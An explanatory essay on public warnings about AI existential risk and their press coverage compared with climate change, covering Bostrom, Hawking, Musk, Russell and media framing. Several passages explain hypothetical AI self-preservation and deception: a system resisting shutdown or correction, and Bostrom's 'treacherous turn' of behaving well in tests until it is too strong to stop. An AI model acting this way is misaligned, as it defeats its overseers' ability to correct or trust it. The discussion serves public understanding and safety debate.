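# Public warnings about AI existential risk, and how their news coverage compares with that of climate change

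## What is the claim about AI risk and climate coverage?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently and drastically limit humanity's future. Since 2014, well-known people including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have warned the public about this risk in newspapers, books, talks and interviews. Campaigners have complained that the press paid it little attention, often comparing its coverage with that of climate change. In August 2022 one of them, Otto Barten, estimated that a typical news outlet published a few articles a year on existential risk from AI and dozens to hundreds on climate change.

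Those numbers describe 2022. AI as a whole now gets several times the news coverage of climate change, and warnings of extinction led the news in September 2026. But most AI stories are not about extinction, so whether the older claim still holds depends on whether one counts all AI coverage or only coverage of extinction risk.

### Existential risk and superintelligence

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and intensity, meaning how badly. Scope can be personal, local or global. A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to live with it, and terminal if it destroys them or cripples them permanently. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom formally defined it as a risk whose bad outcome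 would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Because the definition includes the loss of potential, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for example if human life went on in some form but could never again develop beyond it. Many writers leave this part out. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that the term more often refers to extinction alone. It cites the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which describes a threat to the existence of the entire species.

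Climate change does not fit neatly into the scheme. Bostrom classed moderate global warming as an endurable risk, along with world recessions and threats to biodiversity, but added that an endurable risk can still be very serious and unacceptable. He also listed ways humanity might go extinct, ordered roughly by probability, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth and runaway warming eleventh. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

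Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some versions of the worry about AI don't require superintelligence. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) lists the gaps she sees in the argument for existential risk, which she takes to concern systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

People who build a very capable AI system have to give it goals, and they may get the goals wrong. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. A machine could do this without malice if its goal left out nearly everything people care about and it had enough ability to pursue that goal. When ordinary software has an error, people can notice it and fix it. But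 a system that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or changes the goal, so resisting correction is useful for almost any goal. A system that plans better than people might resist successfully, and then people couldn't fix the mistake. Bostrom explicitly assumes that a large intellectual advantage brings the power to annihilate humankind, which a reader can reasonably doubt. One can also doubt that such systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly, or that anyone will build them soon.

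### The 2022 comment

LessWrong is a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. On 10 August 2022 one of its users, FinalFormal2, asked why members did so little to tell the public about it. FinalFormal2 wanted to get a favourite streamer interested in AI safety but could not think of a public figure to refer him to. In *Why is increasing public awareness of AI safety not a priority?* (2022), the user wrote, "As far as I can see we have no press," and concluded that even bad press would be an improvement.

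Barten was one of the people who answered. He trained as a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, and had founded and sold a start-up in smart charging for electric vehicles. According to *Otto Barten*, his biographical page on the OECD's AI website, he changed direction when he realised that existential risks are even more important than climate. His background in climate probably explains why he used it for comparison.

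In May 2021 he founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. That August, posting as Otto, he introduced it on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The Observatory aims to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate. Its founders paid for it themselves at first and chose to concentrate on traditional media over social media. It places articles, organises events, does research and advises on policy.

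Barten agreed with much of the LessWrong post but not with the idea that nobody had tried. He named seven people who had sought publicity for the warning:

- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX
- Nick Bostrom
- Stephen Hawking
- Sam Harris, a writer and podcast host
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook
- Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a general book on existential risk
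- William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism

He also listed where the message had appeared: op-eds in the *New York Times*, articles in *The Economist*, YouTube videos and TED talks with millions of views, an item on CNN, at least a dozen books and a documentary. He wrote that the public debate is a big place and that coverage was still minimal compared with that of climate change, with "perhaps a few articles per year in a typical news outlet" on AI risk and dozens to hundreds on climate. He described MacAskill as a recent addition to the list, which fits, since MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out that same month.

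This was a practitioner's impression. Barten named no outlet, search term or period, and he wrote "perhaps". If "a few" means three, then by his figures, climate's lead was anywhere from about ten to one to more than a hundred to one. He also had a stake in the answer, because in the same comment he called the area neglected and described the Observatory as, to its knowledge, the only institute working specifically on it. But he was correcting someone who thought there was no coverage, so the comment doesn't seem like an attempt to make the gap look as large as possible.

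He had one actual count to rely on, for one small country, the Netherlands. The Observatory counted seven articles about existential risk and AI in the Dutch national print media in 2021, plus two that it had placed itself in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*. Nine articles is roughly one per national daily for the year, so "a few" seems about right for the Netherlands, or even generous. The Observatory published no count of climate articles in the same papers, so the climate half of the comparison had no similar evidence to support it.

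*Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, a September 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, went further, describing AI safety as "a topic never discussed in the news", although journalists were perfectly comfortable with climate change, wars and pandemics. Taken literally, this was false, as Barten's list shows. Another person in the LessWrong thread also pointed to critical pieces, including one by the psychologist Steven Pinker in *Popular Science* and one by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in the *New York Times*. I think both forum writers had noticed that news coverage of AI safety was rare.

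People in the thread also disagreed about whether climate-sized coverage was worth having. Joe Collman argued that public awareness is hard to reverse, that it can turn a technical problem into a partisan one, and that public pressure is a blunt tool when nobody yet knows what to push for. Someone else offered climate as a cautionary example, saying that the Obama administration cut mercury pollution mostly out of public view, while carbon dioxide, which everybody had heard of, became so political that little got done. A critic replied that the causation runs the other way, and that carbon became a public controversy because regulating it hurts a great many people and businesses. These disagreements affect how to read the comparison, though not whether the gap existed. Calling coverage "minimal" next to climate's suggests that climate gets the right amount, which would have to be argued separately.

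### How researchers count coverage

Researchers can measure news coverage of a topic with a mention count, which is the number of stories that contain chosen words. They pick a set of outlets and a period, then search a news archive for those words. Media Cloud, an open archive of online news, is a common choice. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder publishes such counts for climate coverage every month.

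Most of the difficulty in comparing coverage is choosing the search terms. A search for "existential risk" alone will return a column about the existential risk to a struggling bank, and it will miss a front-page story in which a scientist fears that AI could wipe out humanity but never uses the phrase. Adding "extinction" finds the scientist's story, but also many stories about endangered animals unless the query requires a term for AI. Even then, it misses stories about people permanently losing control of AI and surviving, which fit Bostrom's definition but not the narrower one. Climate stories are easier to find because nearly everyone who writes about the subject uses "climate change" or "global warming". A keyword comparison may therefore undercount AI coverage more than climate coverage.

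A mention is also much less than a story on the subject. A profile of Musk with one line about his fears of AI counts the same as a long investigation of those fears, and a report on a flood counts as climate coverage if one sentence mentions warming. Somebody has to read a story, or train a classifier to read it, to find out what it is mainly about. The Observatory's own measure falls between the two methods. It counted articles in major outlets that used the words "existential risk" in a relevant context, which already requires a reader's judgement. It aimed to raise the Dutch number by at least 25% by the end of March 2022, and its two op-eds on top of the existing seven raised it by 29%. With a base that small, the percentage needs the raw numbers next to it.

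Large archives have the opposite problem. Outlets publish more in some years than in others, and an archive may add new outlets, so a raw count can rise even if editors' interest hasn't changed. Researchers correct for this by dividing the count by the total number of stories the same outlets published. Suppose an archive holds 10 stories on AI and extinction among 20,000 in one year, and 15 among 40,000 in the next. The raw count has risen by half, but the share of stories has fallen from 0.05% to under 0.04%. Barten's estimate was a raw count per outlet, which is suitable for comparing two subjects in the same paper in the same year but poorly suited to comparing a large paper with a small one.

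### Publication, volume and belief

Much of the confusion in arguments about "getting the message out" comes from failing to distinguish whether anyone published the warning, how much coverage it got, and whether people believed it. The LessWrong questioner saw no coverage and concluded that there was none. Barten's list of names and outlets shows that people did publish warnings, though one op-ed would have been enough to show that. It doesn't show how much coverage there was, since a newspaper could hardly ever mention the subject even if a dozen books and a few famous talks appeared over eight years. Barten estimates the volume at a few articles a year.

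He was more pessimistic about belief than about either of the other two. He wrote that public communication is a craft, that a weak contribution will probably never be published, and that one that is published will probably fail to convince most of its readers. He drew some comfort from this, because a first article that persuades hardly anyone can't do much damage either. Testing these claims requires surveying readers, because counting articles can't show what readers think. In a later discussion, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, Barten proposed such surveys to find out how well Hawking, Musk and the others had done. The Observatory has since run them. Barten put awareness of existential risk from AI at around 15% of the US public in late 2024, and *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the later figure. Awareness doesn't imply belief, since a person can know of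 the warning and think it silly.

AI coverage includes every story that mentions AI, while existential-risk coverage includes only those that mention it as a possible cause of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control. A newspaper can run hundreds of pieces a year on chatbots, chip makers and homework without mentioning extinction. Barten's estimate concerned only existential-risk coverage, so a large increase in AI news doesn't refute it.

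Barten's climate figure, though, had no such restriction. It counted all newspaper coverage of the subject, from floods and emissions targets to the price of heat pumps, and most of that concerns harm that Bostrom would class as endurable. The comparison therefore sets coverage of AI's most extreme outcome against all coverage of climate change. A stricter test would compare stories about extinction from AI with stories about extinction from runaway warming, and the gap would presumably be far smaller, or might even reverse. The uneven comparison made some sense for Barten's purpose, because he thought extinction was the most important thing about AI and wanted to know how often a newspaper reader would come across it.

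## Who put the warning in newspapers and interviews before 2023?

The worry that Barten wanted newspapers to cover is about as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio discussion programme. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as saying that year that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in *Science* that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off a runaway series of improvements. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in a long *Wired* essay that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans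 an endangered species.

### Hawking and Musk in 2014

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* ran *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by Hawking, Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Starting from a new Johnny Depp film, they wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. They said creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

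They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, so machines more capable than people are possible. Such a machine could repeatedly improve its own design, as Good had realised. They imagined it outsmarting financial markets, manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They also discussed autonomous weapons and economic disruption, so the end of humanity took up only part of a short article.

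Hawking and his co-authors complained in *The Independent* that hardly anyone was preparing for advanced AI. They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how the world was treating AI. The comparison assumes that advanced AI will arrive, which many critics later disputed. They named four non-profit institutes as exceptions, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on that centre's advisory board, according to a notice on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty (Moss, 2014). *The Independent* listed their professorships and prizes but not these advisory roles. The roles were a minor competing interest, though the article was partly an appeal for more work of the kind the centre did.

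The newspaper put only Hawking's name in the headline. He was by far the most famous of the four, but Russell was the only AI researcher among them. Anyone who read only the headline would have taken the warning for a physicist's opinion about another field, and AI researchers made that complaint over the following year.

On 2 August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes." On 24 October, an audience member asked him about AI at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), by Miriam Kramer, includes most of his answer. He said that if he "were to guess at" our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", and that he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level.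 Then he said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He explained that in the stories, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. Musk was so caught up in the subject that he had to ask the next person to repeat her question.

Three of the headlines that followed were:

- Live Science: "Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'"
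- ITPro's *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'*
- International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*, which continued "Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is 'Biggest Existential Threat'"

None of them kept Musk's "guess" or "probably". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote in *TIME* that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms", which is close to the opposite of how he put it. The ranking of AI against Islamist militants and Ebola, both big stories in autumn 2014, seems to have been the reporter's own, as neither comes up in Musk's quoted remarks. ITPro misquoted "demon" as "devil", and the error was still in print in April 2018, when Holley (2018), in *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence*, wrote in the *Washington Post* that Musk had compared AI to "summoning the devil". But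 Live Science and ITPro both printed his hedged sentence further down, so people who read past the headline saw it.

Musk had hardly given a reason for his warning, so readers didn't get one. His demon story is about overconfidence, and doesn't explain why a machine would be hard to control or what it would do to people. The remark seems to have spread anyway. ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat* says Musk's views on AI "first went viral" after he spoke at MIT.

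Hawking gave his most famous warning in December 2014, when the BBC asked him about new software for his speech system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He thought the primitive AI of the day was very useful, but he feared AI that could match or surpass humans, because it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

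The BBC's headline was fairly close to Hawking's words, but it dropped "full", which had limited his claim to a kind of AI that did not yet exist. City AM's *Stephen Hawking* opened with a "robot revolution", although none of the BBC's quotations from him are about robots. The BBC also included a milder view from Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", but he also said that nobody could know whether a machine that exceeded human intelligence would help people, ignore them or conceivably destroy them.

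Hawking's reasoning, as the BBC reported it, explained how machines could get ahead of people but not why they would then harm them. He gave a reason in October 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. One came from a teacher who was tired of discussing the *Terminator* films with students whenever AI came up. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say about AI. He replied, much as Bostrom had argued, that the danger came from a very competent machine whose goals differed from ours, not from malice.

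### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, released a mildly worded open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 January 2015. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that it might help to end disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and they did not promise to do anything.

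Five of the seven people on Barten's list signed it: Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, Russell and Ord. So did the founders of DeepMind and several researchers who publicly dismissed the danger, such as Yann LeCun of Facebook, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. A signature therefore showed support for a research programme, but not necessarily concern about the danger.

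The letter didn't mention extinction, but readers of the news could easily have thought it did. Statt (2015) began *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, a story for the technology site CNET, with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", although he put it decades away. He also described the letter as a pledge to keep AI from growing beyond humanity's control. The headline of *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015), on the Irish site Silicon Republic, finished with "to keep AI from ending humanity", and the story was illustrated with a picture of the Terminator. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* had a calmer headline, but it was also wrong, since the signatories had asked for more research. The article summarised the letter reasonably well, but it also repeated Hawking's line from the previous month about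 the end of the human race.

In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, a furious writer at *Popular Science* called the BBC's version of the letter a "falsehood" and found the letter itself remarkably even-handed. He was right about the text, but the reporters had some excuse. The institute behind the letter existed to prevent risks that could wipe out humanity, and two of the letter's most famous signatories had just spent months talking about those risks.

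The institute publicised the coverage. In *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) listed thirteen outlets that had written about the letter, including the BBC, CNET and *Popular Science*. By the start of February, *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) had added *Wired* and the *Financial Times*, and announced that Musk had given the institute $10 million for research. This was wide coverage for a document about research priorities, but the organiser's own list of successes over about three weeks can't show whether any of those outlets returned to the subject.

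### Bill Gates and the replies of 2015

At the end of January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. The BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* printed his answer in full. Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that this should be positive if people managed it well. A few decades later, they would be intelligent enough "to be a concern". He agreed with Musk and some others, and didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

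This was the most moderate of the famous warnings, and "insists" is a strong word for it. Gates did not say what would go wrong. In the same session he talked happily about a Microsoft project to build a personal assistant that would remember everything. The BBC contrasted his answer with the view of Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory. Horvitz said of losing control of such machines, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The BBC also illustrated the story with pictures from three films about intelligent machines.

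By now AI researchers were getting irritated. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) described Gates as joining "the A.I. panic of 2015". When Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, voiced similar fears that spring, a researcher responded in TechCrunch with *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The researcher complained of yet another technology pioneer with no connection to AI, and accused Wozniak, Musk, Hawking and Gates of "poisoning the well" out of fear of something they didn't truly understand. This was a fair description of those four, but it ignored Russell, who had helped to write the standard textbook in the field and whose name had been missing from the headline in May.

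The reply that lasted came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Siegel (2015) shared Ng's interview with the news site Fusion on 27 February. In the full text, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that if people colonised Mars, overpopulation might one day become a pressing problem, with many people dying of pollution, but that this might be hundreds of years away and "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

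Ng also argued that people must learn very differently from software, because translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and he saw no path to it from the software of the time. He thought job losses were the bigger worry. Asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, he didn't really answer, as his interviewer pointed out.

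He was also answering a slightly different claim. He spoke of software turning evil and becoming conscious, but neither Hawking's argument nor Bostrom's depends on malice or consciousness. Musk's talk of a demon had encouraged this confusion. His own message also changed as it was repeated, and the short version makes the worry sound silly. Fortune (2016) reported that he said at a conference in March 2016, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In the longer version, he had conceded that the problem could become serious and had said only that he couldn't do useful work on it yet.

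*The Economist* took both sides of this argument seriously. Its 2014 review of *Superintelligence* concluded that the arrival of a second intelligent species would have effects "far-reaching enough to deserve hard thinking". Russell later quoted this line in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* as a classic British understatement. In May 2015 the magazine published a longer article on AI. According to one reader's blog post, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), the article discussed the warnings from Gates, Hawking and Musk, explained how the technology worked, and argued that people were too scared. A count of existential-risk coverage would include an article like this, although it may well have left its readers less worried.

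### Musk, the governors and Zuckerberg in 2017

At a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017, Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked Musk whether robots would take everyone's jobs. According to e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk replied that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and that he didn't think people fully appreciated it. He said car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs had harmed some people but not society as a whole. He added that governments usually regulate an industry only after bad things have happened and the public has complained for years, which would be too late for AI.

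This time Musk gave a reason, though it was about companies rather than machines. He argued that a company that doesn't build AI will lose to a competitor that does, so all of them have to race, and shareholders will ask why they aren't going faster. Only a regulator can tell every company to pause until it is safe to go on. This explains why firms might build something dangerous even if they know the danger, but still not how the machine would cause a catastrophe. Musk also said that people wouldn't react until they saw robots "going down the street killing people", an image that probably didn't help explain it.

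Morris (2017) took his headline, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, from a phrase that isn't in the transcript, though Musk may have used it at another point in the session. Morris's other quotations also differ from the transcript by a word or two, so neither is a perfect record. NPR (2017), the American public radio network, opened its report with "existential threat" but later quoted Musk as saying "existential risk". It added that some governors were sceptical about regulating a technology still in development, and that Musk then suggested that the government start by gaining insight into current research. NPR also repeated critics' charge, from a *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd, that Musk cared less about saving the world than about "buffing his brand".

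Eight days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was broadcasting live from his backyard. According to CTV News (2017), a viewer who had seen an interview in which Musk called AI his biggest fear asked what Zuckerberg thought. Zuckerberg said he was really optimistic and that AI would save lives through better health care and self-driving cars. He didn't understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and in some ways he thought it was "pretty irresponsible". On 25 July Musk tweeted that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited." When someone suggested that Musk argue his case in a well-written blog piece, he answered that a movie on the subject was coming soon.

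*Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) began with "Popcorn, please" and called Musk's tweet his latest punch. The next day, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) noted that Zuckerberg had just posted about a prize-winning Facebook paper on AI, perhaps to show that he understood the subject. It also quoted Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, who said that many researchers had tried to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers, without effect.

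Musk and Zuckerberg, two of the richest people in technology, had disagreed in public about whether AI could end civilisation, but neither had explained why the other was wrong. Zuckerberg talked about AI's benefits, which Musk hadn't denied, and Musk's comments were about Zuckerberg himself, so reporters had little argument to report. In 2014, Live Science had mentioned both men as investors in Vicarious, an AI company trying to build an artificial brain that could think like a person.

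### Russell answers the sceptics

Russell supplied most of the argument that these exchanges lacked. In October 2019, the month his book *Human Compatible* came out, Russell (2019) made his case in the *New York Times*. He wrote that engineers usually give a machine an objective and judge its intelligence by how well it achieves that objective. If they get the objective wrong and the machine is more intelligent than they are, they lose. For example, a superintelligent machine told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels might conclude that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Switching it off would be no easier than beating a superhuman chess program, because it would have anticipated the attempt.

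Russell also proposed a remedy, which Musk and Hawking hadn't done in any detail. He argued that a machine should aim at what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is. If someone tries to switch the machine off, it can infer that it is about to do something unwelcome, so it has a reason to let them. Russell wrote that such machines would always defer to humans, however intelligent they became. That seems too strong, because a machine that grew confident about what people wanted would have less reason to defer. He thought the research could take a decade and would need regulation to back it up. Later that month, the *New York Times* also published Melanie Mitchell's critical piece.

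He argued against the critics by name in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers. The print article was titled "It's Not Too Soon to Be Wary of AI", but the magazine gave the online version a blunter headline, "Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong".

Russell replied to Ng that the right time to start on a problem depends partly on how long the solution will take. If astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He compared this to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The asteroid example is a good answer to the claim that the problem is too far away, but a weaker answer to Ng's other point, that he didn't yet know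 how to do anything useful about it, because engineers have a fair idea of how to deflect an asteroid. Russell's research proposals answer that point better.

During the quarrel with Musk, Zuckerberg had said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell disagreed. He argued that without the benefits nobody would build AI, so there would be no danger, and that people won't get the benefits unless they deal with the risks. He gave nuclear power as an example. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much new nuclear capacity per year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident.

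Russell disagreed more fundamentally with LeCun, who held that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied that nobody needs to build one in, because staying switched on helps with nearly any objective. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell answered that it might understand this and still have no reason to care, if its objective left those problems out. Both replies are strong if future AI works by planning how to achieve a fixed objective. Russell called this the standard model of the field and largely assumed that it would continue, but a sceptic didn't have to accept that assumption.

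Russell kept giving interviews after the book. On a Carnegie Council podcast in February 2020, he discussed why he feared that AI could destroy the world, and also talked about self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and international governance (Russell and Woodson, 2020).

### Bursts of coverage and the gaps between them

Musk's remarks at MIT, Hawking's BBC interview, the open letter and Gates's answer all came within fourteen weeks. The governors' speech and the quarrel with Zuckerberg came within two weeks in July 2017, and Russell's two articles appeared in the same month as his book. Often the subject came up only because someone asked about it. An audience member asked Musk at MIT, and a Reddit user asked Gates. Hawking and Musk both gave their most alarming answers to milder questions, Hawking's about speech software and Musk's about jobs. In these cases, the reporters were covering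 a famous person's startling remark and had not set out to investigate AI.

This suggests that coverage jumped when a celebrity spoke and then fell back to almost nothing. But the pattern may come from the search method, since a search for statements by famous people will find bursts around those people whatever newspapers printed in other months. Testing it would require monthly counts of stories that mention AI and extinction, including months when nobody well known was talking about it.

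Journalists did at least some follow-up. Four days after the governors' meeting, Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, was looking into how states could respond. Dowd's article in *Vanity Fair* and the long one in *The Economist* also took more work than reporting a tweet.

More examples come from a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which used ten real media items listed in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023). One, a CNBC story from November 2017, quoted Hawking in its headline as warning that AI could be the "worst event in the history of our civilization". Hawking had told a conference in Lisbon that AI could be the biggest event in that history or the worst, and that nobody knew which. The list also includes two articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, a 500-word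 explanation of the risk from *Vox* and an opinion piece from the *Washington Post*, none with a celebrity in the headline. The *Washington Post* published its piece, "What is the worst-case AI scenario? Human extinction.", on 31 August 2022, three weeks after Barten's comment.

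## Which books, talks and films carried the warning?

Most newspaper stories about the early warnings reported a famous person's conclusion without the argument for it. The full argument was in books, and from 2015 shorter versions appeared in talks, essays and videos, some of which reached millions of people.

### Barrat and Bostrom

James Barrat, an American documentary-maker, published *Our Final Invention* in October 2013. The title comes from Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Barrat argued that an AI as capable as a person would soon redesign itself into something much more capable, and would then compete with people for resources. He thought companies and armed forces were moving too fast to work out how to prevent this. In the preface to a second edition in 2023, he wrote that he was pleased many researchers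 had since joined in the warning, but also that he was frightened.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile, Khatchadourian (2015) wrote that Bostrom had applied the methods of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the edges of academic life, and had not set out to be deeply original.

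Like Good and Barrat, Bostrom expected AI to improve its own design. He thought it would probably go from human level to far beyond it within a few years at most, and possibly within days. The first project to get there might be so far ahead that no rival or government could stop its machine.

The machine's next actions would depend on its goals. Bostrom argued that a system could be brilliant at planning and still have almost any goal, however pointless. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He also argued that almost any goal would give the system a reason to resist correction and gather resources, which he called instrumental convergence.

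Giving the machine a good goal is harder than it sounds. If asked to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Its makers might not find the fault in tests, because a weak system with bad goals would do best by behaving well until it was too strong to stop. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. It is perhaps the most troubling idea in the book, because it means that good behaviour in a laboratory is poor evidence of safety. It is also very hard to check, because a safe system would look the same as a dangerous one that was waiting to act.

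Bostrom began *Superintelligence* with a fable in which some sparrows decide to raise an owl to help them build their nests. Only one of them, Scronkfinkle, wants to think about how to tame an owl before they bring one home, and Bostrom dedicated the book to him.

Much of this depends on how fast AI improves. If it improved over decades and many systems had similar abilities, people could see some failures and correct them before any one system got far ahead. According to Khatchadourian, many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction, partly because the AI of 2015 could barely guide a robot to open a door. That objection was about how soon the problem would arrive, and later progress in AI has weakened it. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the debate "is really about religion", which doesn't rebut any step of the argument.

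*Superintelligence*, which Khatchadourian called a *Times* best-seller, was 17th on the newspaper's list of best-selling science books for August 2014. That is a good result for a difficult book from a university press, but it doesn't suggest a mass audience. The book's influence came more from who read it. Musk and Gates both recommended it, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, wrote that year that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. Bostrom was soon travelling abroad nearly every month to speak, including at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington.

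### How Russell's argument differs

Russell published *Human Compatible* in October 2019. He started from the fixed objectives that AI engineers were already giving their machines, whereas Bostrom had started from what a superintelligent machine could do. Russell thought fixed objectives were a mistake at any level of ability, and that the mistake would be more harmful in more capable machines. His argument therefore doesn't depend on a sudden jump in intelligence or a single project far ahead of the rest.

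The two also differ on remedies. Bostrom examined many ways to confine a superintelligence or give it suitable goals, and found serious problems with most of them. Russell proposed three principles: a machine should aim only at what people want, start out unsure what that is, and learn it mainly from their behavior.

He used a small calculation to explain why such a machine would let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is about to book a hotel for a woman called Harriet. As far as it knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely.

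- If the robot books at once, the average result is +10.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it asks first, Harriet will switch it off whenever the booking would be bad for her, which is 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases the booking is worth +30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18.

The robot does best by asking, even though it expects the booking to be good. In general, if the unknown value is *U*, asking is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the better of the other two options. But if the robot were certain the booking was worth +10, asking would gain it nothing. The calculation also assumes Harriet knows what is good for her. If she often stopped the robot when it was about to help, it could do better by ignoring her.

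Reviewers mostly liked the book. Ian Sample in the *Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year, and it made the longlist for the *Financial Times* and McKinsey business book award. James McConnachie wrote in *The Times* that it was "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs", because its technical parts were too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy.

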